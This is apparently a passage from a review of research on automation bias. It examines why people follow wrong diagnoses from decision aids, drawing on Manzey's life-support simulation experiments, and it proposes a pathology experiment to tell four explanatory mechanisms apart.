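These results make it harder to treat adjustment and replacement as rival accounts of how people generally behave. The same task can produce either pattern depending on how good the aid is, and the model allows for mixtures, in which part of the evidence comes from the advice and the rest from the screen. The results don't show that participants stopped looking at the aircraft when the aid was better. If they had stopped, they would have had no evidence against its wrong verdicts, and would rarely have answered correctly when it was wrong, and then only by guessing.

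Relying more directly on the better aid was also sensible. A verdict that is right 95 per cent of the time justifies odds of 19 to 1, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time justifies 3 to 1. If the aid and the participant err independently and all errors are equally serious, a participant whose own evidence favours "no conflict" by 9 to 1 should reject the weaker aid's "conflict" but accept the stronger aid's. When the stronger aid is wrong, that participant makes a commission error despite having weighed the evidence correctly.

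People may even give such verdicts too little weight. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their cut-off in the direction of the aid's verdict, but by less than they should. Someone who should reject a verdict only when their own evidence against it is at least 9 to 1 might reject it at 3 to 1. They would make fewer commission errors than an ideal user of the same aid, but more errors overall.

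### What people opened before following a wrong diagnosis

Response times don't show what people looked at before they answered. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin recorded this using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something in the oxygen or nitrogen supply fails, an alarm comes on and an aid gives a diagnosis. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for only 10 seconds. The computer logs every click. Confirming most faults takes two to four readings, and the most complex faults also require the operator to try out controls.

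In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students trained for four and a half hours and took the test on another day. The 42 who had an aid knew it was not perfect, and the researchers had told them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong, and 18 of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not hard to identify.

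Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so skipped checks do not explain their errors. The other seven had opened only some. On average, the 18 had opened about as many of the necessary readings as the students who rejected the diagnosis.

While the aid was right, the two groups did not differ in how long they spent on each reading. When it was wrong, students who rejected its diagnosis spent much longer per reading than before, while students who followed it kept to their usual pace. Noticing the contradiction probably caused the extra time, rather than the reverse. But students who noticed it and then struggled to decide whether to trust the aid should also have slowed down, so the steady pace suggests that most of those who erred had not noticed the contradiction.

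Manzey and colleagues found some signs that people cut back on checking. Students opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings for the simplest faults, but completed 91.1 per cent of the necessary checks for the most complex. Over the session, they also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. The group whose aid carried out the whole repair reduced the hardest checks the most, mainly by omitting the control actions. Replacement predicts this kind of reduction, but it was small, and it was no larger among the students who later made the error.

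### Seen but not registered

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave 88 students the aid that carried out repairs, which made a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. As soon as a student accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the program stopped, and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and how the critical ones related to each other. Manzey and colleagues later published this experiment, with the same students, as the second in their 2012 paper.

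| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students given the wrong diagnosis | 42 | 88 |
| Students who followed it | 18 | 11 |
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened all the necessary readings | 11 | 5 |
| Of these, could not report them correctly | not asked | 4 |
| Of these, reported them correctly | not asked | 1 |

Three of the four who could not report the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings related to each other, although the log showed that he had opened both. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall everything they had checked. Of the 11 who followed it, only one knew that the readings contradicted it, and he could not clearly explain his decision.

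Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that the four processed the readings inattentively, and liken this to a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The questions came straight after the decision, so forgetting probably doesn't explain much. But a student who saw the low flow, doubted it and accepted the aid's diagnosis might also remember a normal reading a moment later. A click shows only that the reading was on the screen, and a student who clicked out of habit may have been looking elsewhere. The students also had two side tasks, recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicking on an icon that appeared at random. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention.

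Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed. For 11 of these 16, all from the first experiment, timing is the only clue to whether they noticed the contradiction. The 13 with incomplete checks don't clearly support replacement either. They had missed at least one necessary reading, but many may still have seen part of the contradicting evidence. Almost all students who had never seen the aid fail skipped some checks, but only a minority of them accepted the wrong diagnosis.

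*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow an aid without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite being aware of such evidence. The article associates the weak form with negligence. The four students' cases don't fit neatly into either form, because the students had consulted the evidence but were not aware that it contradicted the aid.

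Seeing the aid fail early made students much less likely to follow its wrong advice later. Of the 44 students who saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no early failure. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure went on to open 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92.0 per cent for the others. The first group's trust in the aid gradually recovered, but they kept checking thoroughly, so a trust rating is a poor substitute for a log of what people do.

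The kind of failure also seems to matter. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms during training. Those participants watched the alarm more closely and made fewer omission errors. But they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly, and they made as many commission errors as participants who had only been told about possible failures. If people had formed one overall opinion of the aid, missed alarms should have made them doubt its diagnoses too.

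People in the response-time studies and the checking studies had very different amounts of experience with wrong advice. Each participant in the 2021 aircraft experiment saw 120 wrong verdicts and received feedback after every error, whereas the life-support students saw a wrong diagnosis only once or twice. People may fail to register a contradiction mostly when an aid that has always been right is wrong for the first time.

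### Four mechanisms and the traces they leave

Participants in the life-support experiments chose from a list of possible faults, with no diagnosis halfway between two others, so these experiments cannot test partial adjustment. On a graded scale, a pathologist could make a commission error in four ways. They may adjust too little from the software's figure, adopt the figure in place of their own judgment, look at the contradicting tissue without registering it, or weigh the software's advice sensibly and still be wrong by chance.

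| Mechanism | What the person examines | Time spent when the advice is wrong | Recall of the contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Enough to judge whether a value is plausible | Longer when the advice is further from plausible | Accurate |
| Replacement | Little or nothing | Short, however wrong the advice | None |
| Seen but not registered | Everything needed | The same as when the advice is right | Wrong or missing |
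| Reasonable weighting | Enough to form an estimate | Longer when the evidence conflicts | Accurate |

Suppose the software shows 30 for the invented slide and four pathologists report 30. One started from 30, found it plausible and saw no reason to adjust. Another copied it. A third examined the right area of tissue but did not register that it was inflammation. The fourth has learned that the software uses everything they would use themselves and more, and so gives its estimate full weight. All four answers match the advice and count as wrong under the 25 per cent rule.

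A larger error by the software rules out some mechanisms but leaves more than one. If the software shows 60, a pathologist who adjusts from that figure should still stop near 35. One who reports 60 may have copied the figure, failed to register what the tissue showed, or trusted a program that had never been far wrong. An intermediate answer such as 36 is also ambiguous, because it could come from insufficient adjustment or from sensible weighting of the advice.

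Reasonable weighting is particularly hard to rule out because it can also explain why a person didn't check the advice. Checking takes time, and in the life-support task the oxygen could drift out of range while the student was opening readings. After 18 correct diagnoses, skipping a check may be reasonable, unless the consequences of an undetected error are serious enough. An experiment therefore has to set those consequences and tell participants what they are.

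### An experiment that could separate them

No study described so far combines advice known to be wrong, a fine scale and a record of what people examined. An experiment with all three could use tissue images in which a computer has placed the cells, so that the true tumour share is known exactly. Participants would answer in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the software would suggest numbers such as 43 or 58, which few people would choose by chance.

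The software would be close to the truth on most slides, because people have no reason to rely on a program that is usually wrong. On the rest, its figure would be off by an amount that the researchers choose at random from several values. Some people would then see accurate advice on a given slide, while others would see a small or large error on the same slide. The next table shows what each mechanism predicts for the invented slide, for a pathologist who would say 20 without the software and finds anything up to 35 plausible. The prediction for reasonable weighting uses the example from the discussion of fixed weights, in which the software is badly wrong on one slide in ten.

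| Software shows | Insufficient adjustment | Replacement, or seen but not registered | Reasonable weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 40 | 35 | 40 | 33 |
| 60 | 35 | 60 | 42 |
| 80 | 35 | 80 | 34 |

An experiment with only one size of error could easily mislead. At 80, a person who adjusts too little and one who weighs the software's advice sensibly give almost the same answer. Their answers differ most at 60, but the whole series distinguishes them better than any one row, because the first person's answers level off while the second's rise and then fall. The rise and fall depends on people knowing how often the software fails badly, so they would need practice slides with the true answers.

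The control group, which judges the slides without advice, could also give the lowest and highest values its members would accept for each slide, so that the researchers would know the plausible range in advance. Otherwise, a supporter of the insufficient-adjustment explanation could account for almost any answer by assuming a wide range.

Half of the people with advice would see the software's figure before judging, and the other half would judge first. Someone who weighs the two sources sensibly should reach the same answer in either order. Someone who adjusts from the software's figure should end closer to it when they see it first. Only people who see the figure first can adopt it instead of forming their own judgment, because the others have already formed one. A time limit on some slides would also test the effect of hurry, as described earlier.

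The program could record checking by blurring the slide and sharpening one region at a time when the participant clicks on it, much as the life-support display hides its readings. On slides with wrong advice, the software's mistake should have a visible cause in one region, such as a patch of inflammation that it has counted as tumour. The program would log whether the participant opened that region and for how long, and an eye tracker would show whether they looked at it. After one of these slides, the program would stop and ask the participant what was in that region.

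Researchers can ask each person that question only once, because people who expect it will start memorising what they see. The slide it follows also matters, because people respond differently once they have caught the software in a large error, as the drop from 9 errors in 44 to 2 in 44 shows. The cleanest data on unregistered evidence would come from each person's first slide with wrong advice. At the rate of 9 in 44, collecting 100 commission errors this way would take about 490 people, far more than the 28 in the pathology experiment, and most of them would have to be trained students.

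Response-time models need a different kind of task. Boag and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, stress that the models give valid results only when the task closely matches their assumptions. The models assume one quick choice between two answers, but a pathologist may spend a minute opening regions of a slide. A separate part of the experiment could therefore show small images for a few seconds and ask only whether more than a quarter of the cells are cancerous, hundreds of times per person, with aids of different reliability. Fast errors would suggest that the advice drives the answer, and slow errors that it slows the uptake of evidence against the advice.

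Even this experiment would compress what happens over months or years at work into hours, a limitation that Manzey and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiment. Pathologists who use such software every day would bring their checking habits with them.
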